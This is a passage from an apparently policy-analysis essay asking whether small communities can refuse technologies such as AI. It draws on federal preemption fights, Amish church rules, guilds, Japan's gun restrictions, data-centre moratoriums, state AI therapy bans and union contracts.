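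Federal pressure can work without a court victory, however. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported in April that the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over its AI discrimination law. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided whether to block it. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The litigation may have contributed, but the legislature had also amended the law before it began.

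The commission's July proposal used Colorado's original law as its example, but the state had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Other states could still read the proposal as a warning about what might happen if they passed a similar law.

Minnesota has about as many residents as Colorado, and it has so far kept its ban on AI nudification, which passed with 197 legislators in favour and one against (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The Justice Department supported xAI there too (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, August 2026), but the judge twice refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused the second time mainly because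 xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The decision therefore doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

Population can't explain the two states' different experiences. A ban on fake nude images has few opponents, whereas Colorado's law affected many ordinary businesses. A very large population doesn't protect a state from federal pressure either. California has passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, and according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), the order hits it hardest.

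Whether a political unit has a government above it matters more than its size. An independent island of 300,000 people has none, while California, with nearly 40 million, does. An American town has two, since its state can usually override it as well. Dividing a country into self-governing towns would protect them from being overridden only if they became independent, and each would then have to negotiate trade and defence alone. Size may still affect how well a place can defend itself in court, because a $2 million lawsuit costs about 33 cents per person in a state of six million and $400 per person in a town of 5,000.

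Preemption can leave some local rules in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June an early version of the House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan later introduced as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave states free to make rules for those who use AI. A state could probably still require its hospitals to have a doctor read every scan, even if it could not require the software's developer to undergo an audit.

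In November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state protections but leave stronger ones in place. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which may improve the proposal's chances there. Like the minimum tax that helps both countries in Kanbur and Keen's model, a federal floor would limit how far a neighbouring state could undercut a strict one, while still letting the strict state exceed the minimum. A federal ceiling would also reduce undercutting, but by making the strict state loosen its rule.

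With a floor, courts or officials would have to decide which rules are more protective, which won't always be obvious. If federal law required a doctor to approve every scan, and a town instead required each hospital to employ four diagnosticians, the town could argue that its rule preserved more human skill, while a hospital that wanted to cut those jobs could argue that the town's rule protected patients less.

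## What do earlier refusals of technology show about size?

The Amish are the best evidence that a small society can refuse technology its neighbours have adopted. They are a Christian group who live mainly in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana and travel by horse and buggy. Most of their churches forbid members to own cars or televisions or to connect their homes to public electricity.

Much larger groups have also resisted new technology. Craft guilds kept labour-saving methods out of whole European cities, and according to a popular book, Japan gave up the gun when it had tens of millions of people.

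### How an Amish church decides on a device

About 421,200 Amish people lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). They belonged to 3,285 church districts, or congregations, so the average district had about 128 people, including children. Most districts have between 20 and 40 households.

Each district has its own Ordnung, mostly unwritten rules on matters such as clothing, leisure and technology. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* explains that members promise to obey it when they are baptised and affirm it twice a year, before communion. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* reports that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote when a district reviews its rules. The bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay approval of a new device or ignore the device while it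 spreads.

Districts make many of their decisions between these reviews. A district may forbid telephones in the home without saying how far away a shared telephone must be. One family might put theirs at the end of the lane and another in a workshop beside the house. The church may gradually accept the workshop telephone if nobody objects, or, if it causes trouble, tell the family to move it, even after several years.

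Churches have also given up technology that their members were already using. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively disconnected them in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused a series of conflicts. Families later shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes. Many districts similarly distinguish between using a technology and owning it, so a man may hire a driver but not buy a car. This makes a refusal easier to keep, because members can still reach a distant customer or a hospital.

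The Amish can also see how a technology affects other people before deciding whether to adopt it. Jameson Wetmore, a social researcher quoted in UnHerd, says they use other Americans "as an experiment". A town could also wait to see how diagnostic software worked elsewhere, but it would have to keep paying its diagnosticians in the meantime.

Members who break the Ordnung face discipline and possibly excommunication. Other members then shun them by limiting social contact. Ems writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that shunning can be devastating. Someone who grew up in a district and works with its members may lose most of their friends at once.

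### Why the Amish have lasted

At least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. Families average five children, so about four join and one doesn't. If couples had only two children each, the same retention rate would shrink the population by more than half in five generations. Converts would not make up the difference, since researchers at Penn State found only 154 outsiders who had joined over the past 70 or 80 years. An ordinary town that refused AI would need to keep a larger share of its children or attract newcomers who agreed with its rules.

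The young people who leave also make it easier for the rest to agree. Those who most want a car or a smartphone can refuse baptism, which means they never vote on the Ordnung. The adult members have all chosen to belong, like the founders the LessWrong commenter imagined, though their families and upbringing gave them strong reasons to.

Amish churches have stayed small while the Amish population has grown. The Amish had 200 church districts in 1951, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, and have about 16 times as many now. A district that becomes too large to meet in a member's home can divide, and families who disagree with their church can start a settlement elsewhere. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, and Elizabethtown College lists conflicts over churches or their leaders among the usual reasons for starting one.

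Small congregations seem to hold together better than large ones. Stein, Corcoran and colleagues (2020), in *Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction*, used directories to trace family ties within one Amish church over time. Congregations were less cohesive when they were larger, and more cohesive congregations kept more of their members. But splitting a congregation reduced its cohesion if the people who left were central to its network of families. A country that divided itself into towns might similarly lose some of the ties that helped people cooperate.

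Strictness appears to matter too. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* gives figures for three Amish groups in Ohio in 2005. The very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97% of their children, the Old Order Amish 86% and the more liberal New Order Amish 60%. All three groups have small districts, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

Strict rules may not be the cause either. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports a similar pattern and includes an explanation from the sociologist Donald Kraybill. The more conservative Amish tend to live in more secluded places, and the outside world can seem intimidating to their children, while children from progressive families have less to adjust to if they leave. Strict rules may therefore last partly because they leave members unprepared to live without them.

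### What the Amish depend on

Each Amish district makes its own rules, but Nolt writes that members consider the opinions of neighbouring districts, with which they want to stay in fellowship. Young people can also marry into other districts, and businesses sell equipment designed for Amish customers across the country. The group that sustains the refusal of a technology is therefore much larger than the district that votes on it.

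Amish districts reach very different decisions about technology. By 2015, mobile phones had been fairly common for at least a decade among the Amish around Shipshewana, Indiana. The ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York would not speak into a landline, and asked neighbours, including a local anthropology professor, to make calls for them. If small size reliably led to refusal, these communities should have been more alike in their use of phones.

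New devices enter Amish communities mainly through trade. Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. In one settlement that Ems studied, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up their mobile phones, so the settlement compromised on a landline telephone attached to a box that connects to the mobile network. The crew powers it from a car's cigarette lighter. It is awkward to carry, cannot send texts or reach the internet, and lets everybody nearby hear the conversation.

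The compromise addresses the monitoring problem as well as the commercial one. In 2014, an Amish businessman complained to young people in Lancaster that internet phones make each person's choices private, so the church can no longer discuss them. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules. Members and leaders constantly renegotiate what counts as proper use, so she does not regard this as simple cheating. Even so, if a congregation of 128 people with the power to shun cannot stop its members from owning mobile phones, a town may have great difficulty stopping its doctors from using AI on theirs.

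Working for outsiders does not always weaken a community. Most men in the Geauga settlement in Ohio had become wage labourers by the time Greksa (2002) studied it, but the share of adult children who left the church had not risen. In Lancaster, the same change coincided with more departures. This difference is a reason to doubt that outside trade must eventually end a community's refusal of technology.

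The Amish also rely on a large country that has adopted what they refuse. Its army defends them, its courts protect their land, and its citizens buy their furniture and houses. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists government exemptions from the military draft, school attendance up to the age of 16, and Social Security, the federal pension system. A society of 421,200 people with no such protector would have to pay for its own defence, and might find it harder to do without the technology its rivals used.

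### Craft guilds and competition between cities

A craft guild was an association of people in the same trade, usually in one town, with the power to decide who could practise it and how. Its members could lose work to methods that needed less labour. A guild was also small enough for its members to watch one another, so it had many of the advantages Olson expected of small groups.

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, ask why such resistance eventually failed. China had a far larger market than England but industrialised much later. Many economic theories predict the opposite, because an inventor in a large market can spread the cost of a new method over more sales. Desmet and colleagues add guilds, which in their model block labour-saving methods until competition between cities makes blocking unprofitable. The end of resistance therefore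 depends on how strongly the guilds' territories compete rather than on the size of the market.

An invented example shows how competition could change a guild's mind. Two towns have 100 weavers each, and every weaver makes 10 cloths a year. A new loom would double a weaver's output and lower the price of cloth enough to raise total sales by 20%. If bad roads keep the towns from trading, a town that adopts the loom will sell 1,200 cloths and need only 60 weavers, so its guild has good reason to forbid the loom.

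Once a better road lets the cheaper town take all the customers, the number of weavers with work depends on what both towns do.

| | Other town refuses the loom | Other town adopts the loom |
|---|---|---|
| **This town refuses** | 100 weavers here, 100 there | 0 here, 120 there |
| **This town adopts** | 120 here, 0 there | 60 here, 60 there |

Each guild now protects more jobs by allowing the loom, whatever the other does. But if both allow it, each town ends up with 60 weavers instead of 100. The guilds could avoid this only by agreeing with each other, and every additional town on the road would make agreement harder. Each guild's rule has failed because of the road, even though neither guild has grown or become less united.

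Desmet and colleagues support the model with historical evidence on guilds, innovation and competition between places. They also calibrate it, choosing its numbers to fit known facts, and find that it correctly predicts when industrialisation began and when Europe pulled ahead of China. This result is encouraging but not decisive, because other explanations, such as England's cheap coal and high wages, also fit the timing. The mechanism seems better supported than the claim that it explains the whole difference between England and China.

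### Could a divided Europe have stopped an invention?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that because Europe's many states competed with one another, a ruler who suppressed a new idea could not stop it from developing elsewhere. Thinkers in trouble at home could move, as Descartes and Hobbes did, or publish abroad. A single ruler of the whole continent might have been able to silence them.

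If one emperor has a 90% chance of choosing to suppress an invention, the invention has a 10% chance of surviving. If 50 independent rulers each have that same 90% chance, about 45 of them will suppress it, but the chance that all 50 will is only about 0.5%. A divided continent can therefore have many successful local refusals and still be almost certain to develop the technology. The places that refused it would then face competition from the few that did not.

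Mokyr does not think political division was enough by itself. India and the Middle East were also fragmented for much of their history but did not have an industrial revolution. He argues that Europe's scholars shared a community that crossed national borders, so an idea that survived in one country could reach readers in all the others. AI developers can spread their work even faster by publishing a model online for anyone in the world to download.

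A single ruler with the power to stop a technology may also use that power to promote one. An emperor eager for AI could impose it on every town, including those that would have refused it. Mokyr's argument implies that large, unified states are better able to stop an invention, but not that they are more likely to want to.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described an apparent case of a country refusing a technology in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Japanese armies used guns heavily in the civil wars of the 1500s. Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword and stayed almost free of guns for more than 200 years after 1637. He thought this proved that people can control technology. In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a reviewer for Dartmouth Alumni Magazine doubted that an oddity from a peaceful, feudal and closed country could prove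 this.

Historians of Japan have since rejected the central claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their case. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns. But officials mainly wanted swords, which marked a man as one of the warrior class, and they let villagers keep guns to hunt and to protect crops from animals.

Surviving records show that guns remained common. In part of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. Villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.

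Japan did restrict the use of guns against people. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Protesting villagers and their lords also kept to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. Villages handled much of the daily control of guns. One village refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because it considered him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted. A country of perhaps 30 million people thus relied on groups small enough to judge a neighbour's character, much as the Wolong reserve relied on small groups of households.

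*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) similarly describes guns that became farm tools for villagers and ceremonial objects for warriors. But the government did suppress gun-making. It limited authorised production to a few places and paid gunsmiths a stipend even when they made nothing, so they would not look for unauthorised customers. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, but only about 500 a year by the end of the century.

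Perrin may have been partly right. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the historian Alexander Astroth, who argues that the government deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, and that peace alone does not explain the decline. On this account, Japan kept its old guns but refused better ones. It could do this because it fought no foreign power for two centuries. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan's rulers had to rearm quickly.

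### A wider sample

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of valuable technologies that people did not pursue. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three in detail.

| Technology | Estimated value of what people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
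| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid pandemic | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a harmful trial than from blocking a useful one |

Nuclear power is the most useful of the three for testing the effect of size, because each country decided for itself. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) notes that some countries embraced it, some rejected it and others regulated it until new plants became too expensive. Population predicts very little about whether a country uses nuclear power. Austria and Denmark, with about 9 million and 6 million people, have no nuclear power stations, and neither do Italy and Germany, with about 59 million and 84 million. Sweden, with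 fewer than 11 million people, and France, with nearly 70 million, both use nuclear power.

The history of each decision seems more informative than size. The comparative study that Kirchhof introduces in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* includes a chapter on a Swedish referendum that ended up preserving nuclear power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, soon after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, the year of the Fukushima disaster. Coda Story reports that Italy's government now wants to revive the industry and argues that circumstances have changed since those votes. A refusal that depends on the memory of an accident may weaken over time.

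Geoengineering shows how a small group can hold back a technology for everybody. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that politicians and the public tend to defer to what they see as the scientific view, and that a few prestigious people can strongly influence a scientific community. For years, climate scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. A small group may find it easier than a large one to maintain a taboo, but one respected member can also do more to end it.

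AI Impacts also points out that some of these technologies may not have tempted anyone much. Millions of people would benefit from a cooler climate, but a company that paid for it could not easily charge them. By contrast, a hospital that replaces its diagnosticians with AI keeps the savings. The three cases are therefore weak evidence that people can refuse a technology whose profits go to whoever adopts it.

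### The refusals nobody recorded

Collections like this one probably make refusal look easier than it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. These methods find refusals that somebody remembers, so they would seldom find short-lived ones, such as a village that banned a threshing machine in spring and bought one by autumn.

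Small groups' failed refusals are less likely to be recorded, which makes it harder to compare groups by size. A national ban leaves statutes and newspaper reports even if it lasts only a year, while a village's ban may leave no record. If 1,000 villages each have a 1% chance of a lasting refusal and 10 countries each have a 30% chance, there will be about ten lasting village refusals and three national ones. Anyone who counted only the successes would conclude that villages were better at refusing, although each country was 30 times as likely to succeed.

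The Amish statistics have a similar gap. Elizabethtown College counts groups that use horses and buggies and excludes those that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that accepts cars is therefore dropped from the figures instead of being counted as a failed refusal. The horse-and-buggy population continues to grow, but its growth does not show how often small churches that try to refuse cars succeed.

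### What the lasting refusals have in common

The table compares the main cases on the features most likely to explain how long they lasted.

| | Size of the group that decided | Isolation | Unity of rule | Cost of leaving or breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish districts | About 128 people, including children, who do not vote | High in social life, low in trade | Each district decides, with an eye on its neighbours | Often the loss of friends and community |
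| Craft guilds | One trade in one town | High until transport improved | Each town had its own rules | High for a local craftsman, low for a customer who could buy elsewhere |
| Japan's limits on gun-making | About 30 million people | Very high | One government above many local lords | Severe punishment, and a ban on leaving the country |
| Countries without nuclear power | About 6 million to 84 million people | Low, but they can import electricity | One national decision | High, because nobody can build a nuclear plant in secret |

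Heavy penalties for leaving or breaking the rule are more common among the refusals that lasted than small size, unified rule or complete isolation. None of those three is present in every case, since Japan was a whole country under one government, while the Amish have thousands of separate churches and sell to outsiders every day. The penalties help explain why members keep a rule they might privately prefer to drop.

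Protection from rivals who adopt the technology is the feature that best fits all four cases. Bad roads protected the guilds, and the sea and a long peace protected Japan. Countries without nuclear power can buy electricity from neighbours that have it. The American state protects the Amish, and their simple way of life lets them earn less than their competitors without giving up much that they value. When the guilds and Japan lost their protection, their refusals ended, even though the groups were no larger than before. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, especially when failed refusals are so hard to find, but they fit the theory of competition between political units better than a simple advantage of small size.

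Two hospitals in a small town have little of this protection. Patients can drive to a rival that uses diagnostic software. A director who breaks a promise to keep her doctors may lose one or two friends, but she will not have to leave her church, family or country.

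## Who has restricted AI so far, and does size explain it?

Most of the AI restrictions that American towns adopted in 2026 only stop companies from building data centres, so they would do little to help the town's two hospitals. Some governments have instead tried to forbid a capability, such as AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, or to keep a human in a particular job. These three kinds of restriction require different legal powers and burden different people.

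The table lists the main cases from the smallest population to the largest.

| Political unit | Approximate population | What the rule covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochbuie, Colorado | 8,000 | No new AI data centres for five years | In force |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | 30,000 | No new AI data centres for one year | Adopted in November 2026 |
| Holyoke, Massachusetts | 38,000 | No AI data centres | Adopted in June 2026 |
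| Bloomington, Indiana | 79,000 | No distribution or deployment of superintelligence | Passed by the council, vetoed by the mayor |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | 81,000 | No AI-written police reports or automated housing decisions by the city | Draft |
| Nevada | 3.3 million | No direct mental health care by AI | In force since July 2025 |
| Colorado | 6 million | Duties to prevent discrimination by AI | Replaced with a weaker law before it took effect |
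| Illinois | 12.7 million | No therapy by AI | In force since August 2025 |
| New York | 20 million | No state environmental permits for very large data centres for up to a year | In force since July 2026 |
| United States | 340 million | No superintelligence | Bill in Congress |
| European Union | 450 million | Bans on some uses, and duties for high-risk systems | Bans in force since February 2025, high-risk duties postponed |

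### Towns that refuse to host data centres

Holyoke's city council voted 9–4 in June 2026 to ban AI data centres citywide. Gelinas (2026), in *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers*, reports that the vote followed weeks of protest against a $200 million, 20-megawatt data centre planned beside the Connecticut River. The ban doesn't affect AI use in Holyoke, so employers there can still replace staff with software that runs elsewhere.

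Northampton, about ten miles away, followed in November with a one-year moratorium. Cammalleri (2026) reports that the council approved it unanimously, amid local concern about electricity supplies and water pollution. At least three nearby municipalities already had moratoriums, and the small town of Shutesbury had banned data centres.

Lochbuie's moratorium on data centres lasts five years. In *My town passed a data center moratorium. Yours can, too*, its mayor, Jeffery (2026), writes that a single large data centre can use as much water as the whole town. She also objects to the noise, the pollution and the small number of permanent jobs. All these objections would apply equally to a data centre that didn't run AI, so the moratorium is weak evidence that the town wants to resist AI itself.

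National counts of these local refusals differ widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center, an American research group, had found 54 local moratoriums by late July 2026, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities knew of 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. The true number must be higher, because another tracker found almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone.

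*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the largest count. By early September, 270 local governments had adopted a data center moratorium that year and another 25 had extended one. Adhikari works for GatherGov, which sells developers early warning of such decisions. An AI model sorted the meeting records, so some cases may be in the wrong category. But GatherGov follows the meetings of thousands of cities and counties, so it is more likely to notice a vote in a small place.

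### Why data centres are easier to refuse

MultiState, a government relations firm, reported in early 2026 that local moratoriums had made more progress than state ones. It explains this by citing polls in which most people said they would oppose a data centre within three miles of their home. If 5,000 people lived that close to a proposed site, they would make up more than 60% of a town the size of Lochbuie, about 6% of a city the size of Bloomington and less than 0.1% of Colorado. A small political unit has an advantage in this case because the people who would suffer most make up a larger share of its voters and most of the AI's users live elsewhere, not because fewer people have to coordinate.

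A town also gives up fairly little by refusing. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, notes that a very large data centre may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. The town does lose tax revenue and the chance to bargain for community benefits, such as the roughly $15 million that St. Louis negotiated from one developer. But refusing a data centre doesn't put the town's existing employers at a disadvantage, whereas making its hospitals keep their diagnosticians raises the hospitals' costs every year.

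Enforcement is also simple, and the town doesn't need an inspector who understands software. A developer needs permits, land and a large electricity connection, so nobody can run a 20-megawatt data centre in secret.

A town that refuses data centres may still be affected by one nearby. After Lochbuie adopted its moratorium, the neighbouring city of Brighton announced a proposal for a data centre, and Lochbuie's residents expected to see its lights and hear its noise. Brighton's residents also objected. The developer withdrew, and by late October Brighton's council had advanced a one-year moratorium that still needed final approval.

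Towns often copy their neighbours' restrictions instead of undercutting them. Adhikari found discussions of moratoriums in the records of 1,030 jurisdictions, and 88 of them explicitly used another jurisdiction's moratorium as a model or a reason to act. El Monte, California, for example, considered neighbouring Montebello's ordinance as a template. Copying saves the work of drafting a rule, and a town may fear that a project rejected by its neighbour will come there next. Competition over diagnostic software works differently, because a hospital across the border would welcome the patients.

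Larger places have also imposed moratoriums on data centres. Charlotte, North Carolina, which has more than 900,000 residents, unanimously adopted a 150-day moratorium in June, and Montgomery County, Maryland, with more than a million, unanimously adopted an 18-month one. Holyoke is smaller than either, but its council split 9–4, which is not what we would expect if unanimity were much easier in small places. Northampton's council was unanimous, but these four decisions are far too few to measure the effect of size.

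New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium when its governor signed an executive order in July. The law firm Linklaters says the order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The order would not cover a project the size of Holyoke's. New York's legislature had passed a broader bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Quartz (2026) reported that month that the governor had not signed it.

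The title *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026) suggests that the state had almost no data centres of this size when it acted. But by May, developers had asked to connect projects to the grid that would use nearly 12 gigawatts, as much as 600 data centres the size of Holyoke's. The state therefore had many proposals to worry about and few existing owners to offend, much like a town facing its first project.

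State law can also rule out a local moratorium, whatever the size of the community. Bommarito finds that Pennsylvania and Virginia do not allow them. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, concluded that it could not lawfully impose one and instead required new data centres to seek special approval. It would therefore be a mistake to count Loudoun as a large county that failed to agree.

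### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

Bloomington's council tried to forbid a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Sandweiss (2026) explains in *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* that the ordinance covers technology that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. Nobody could distribute or deploy the technology in the city. According to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the city could fine violators or refer them to the county prosecutor.

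The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. On 19 November, Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign it, which counts as a veto in Indiana. The council needed six of its nine votes to override her and could first try on 2 December, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026). The sponsor, Dave Rollo, said he hoped to agree on a revised version with the mayor.

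WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) prints Thomson's reasons in full. She said that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," and asked how officials would identify violations and whether they had the authority to regulate them. Enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity, just after it had strengthened protections against government surveillance. She also worried that the ordinance would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city.

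Her objection about enforcement seems right. If a superintelligent system ran on computers in another state, a Bloomington resident could use it through an ordinary phone, and the city would have no obvious way to know. The same council had voted 7–0 in October to ban automated licence plate readers (Askins 2026, *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*). That ban is much easier to enforce, because somebody has to install the cameras beside a road.

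The unanimous vote is also weak evidence that a small city can agree to give up something valuable. Rollo stressed that the ordinance would not affect the AI that local businesses and Indiana University already use. It would not require residents to stop using any product or employers to rehire anyone. The city would face a harder decision if superintelligence arrived and a Bloomington company wanted to buy it.

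Local leaders hoped that other cities and higher levels of government would follow. A ban in one city of 79,000 would do almost nothing by itself to stop superintelligence development elsewhere.

The US Congress could have a more direct effect, because several of the leading AI companies are American. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In March, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress protected the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. That bill would block data centres to limit what AI can do, which few towns have the power to attempt.

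Bloomington and Congress fit the claim that small units agree more easily but have less power over the outcome. But they are only one city and one national legislature, and Bloomington's own mayor undid the city's agreement.

### Rules that keep people in a job

A draft ordinance in Somerville comes closer to what the two hospitals need. Cortez (2026) reports in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use* that councillors introduced it in November to regulate the city's own use of AI. It would forbid AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, so a person would have to write the reports and make the decisions.

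Somerville is in an unusually good position to adopt such a rule. The city would pay for the extra staff time, so no private employer has a reason to oppose the ordinance. Its police department also doesn't compete for business with neighbouring departments that write reports faster. A town could similarly keep human diagnosticians in a hospital that it owned and funded, as long as taxpayers accepted the cost. Police officers and doctors could still secretly use AI on their phones.

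Illinois and Nevada restrict private employers as well. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 (2025) forbids mental health providers to use AI to treat patients directly, though they may use it for administrative work. It also forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) forbids therapy by AI and limits licensed therapists to using it in a supporting role. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation in Nevada and $10,000 in Illinois.

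Both states already license therapists, so they have a list of practitioners and can threaten their licences. American towns generally can't license therapists, but they do control land use, which helps explain why towns have led on restricting data centres and states on restricting AI therapy. A researcher who looked only at population might wrongly conclude that small and large communities prefer to restrict different things.

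Therapists also had an organisation ready to campaign. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed the state's bill, as Olson's account of professional associations would suggest. But neither law stops people from describing their troubles to a general chatbot at home, so therapists could keep their legal role in treatment and still see fewer patients.

Colorado and the EU attempted broader restrictions, and both retreated. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring, lending and health care. It also gave people the right to appeal some of these decisions to a human. The legislature postponed these duties from February to June 2026, then in May replaced them with a weaker law that is due to start in January 2027.

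The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Some of its outright bans, including one on most uses of AI to read workers' emotions, have applied since February 2025. Its requirements for high-risk systems, which include designing them so that people can oversee them, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once these requirements apply, a hospital will be able to replace most of its diagnosticians with software if somebody oversees it.

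The EU has about 75 times as many people as Colorado, yet both delayed the rules that would cost ordinary businesses the most. The EU kept its bans on a few unpopular uses, and the therapy laws also affect a fairly narrow group of companies. The number of businesses a rule would burden seems to be a better predictor of retreat than the number of people living under it. If so, a rule on diagnostic software might be easier to keep than a general rule against replacing workers, because only hospitals and their suppliers would have a strong reason to fight the software rule.

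### Unions that bargained over replacement

Some unions have won stronger protection against replacement than any town in the table. The Writers Guild of America represented about 11,500 film and television writers when it went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or use its output to reduce a human writer's credit or pay. They also cannot require writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio consents. The guild and the studios renewed these protections in 2026.

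About 47,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike in October 2024, closing ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their new contract, which members ratified in February 2025, lasts until September 2030. It forbids fully automated port equipment and requires employers that introduce certain semi-automated cranes to provide jobs alongside them.

The dockworkers' union had four times as many strikers as the writers' guild, but its members' position in the economy probably mattered more than their number. When every port on two coasts closes, ships cannot easily unload elsewhere, so costs rise within days. Studios could keep releasing finished films for months, which may be why the writers had to hold out much longer. The writers gained leverage in July 2023, when the actors also went on strike. American copyright law helped them too, since it does not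 protect a script written entirely by AI, and studios want to own their scripts.

A union with leverage may still accept machines. The US West Coast dockworkers' union, with about 22,000 members, could also close its ports. In 2008, it accepted a contract that let employers automate terminals, partly because the contract secured other work for its members. If smaller groups were simply better at refusing, the West Coast union should have been the one to hold out.

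Both the writers and the East Coast dockworkers bargained with most of the competing employers at once, so a studio that kept its writers did not have to worry that another major studio would gain an advantage by replacing them. A union contract can cover competing employers on both sides of a political border, which a town's rules cannot. If one union represented the diagnosticians at every hospital within driving distance, including the one across the border, it could demand the same rule from all of them. Such protection is still incomplete, because writers can lose work to foreign studios and a company that reads scans remotely could compete from anywhere.

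*The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a dispute more like the hospitals' own. Mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health care provider, went on strike for six and a half months to win a new contract. They also held a five-day hunger strike and devoted one day of it to the future role of AI in mental health care. Their union now supports a state law that would forbid AI therapy unless a licensed professional remains responsible. Unlike a contract with Kaiser, the law would also bind Kaiser's competitors.

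A union can also use the power of a public body. In Japan, a union asked a labour commission in Tokyo to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages. The two sides settled on terms that favoured the union. Molnar takes this case from the AI Resist List, a new database of resistance to the AI industry. Although the list can illustrate how groups gain leverage, it cannot show whether small groups succeed more often, because it includes almost nobody without their consent and does not try to record every failure.

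### Counting refusals as a share of those who could refuse

As with the historical refusals, counting only the successes could make smaller units look better at refusing than they are. The United States has roughly 19,500 municipalities but only 50 states. If 200 municipalities adopted an ordinance and five states passed a similar law, local restrictions would outnumber state ones 40 to 1, but only about 1% of municipalities would have acted, compared with 10% of states.

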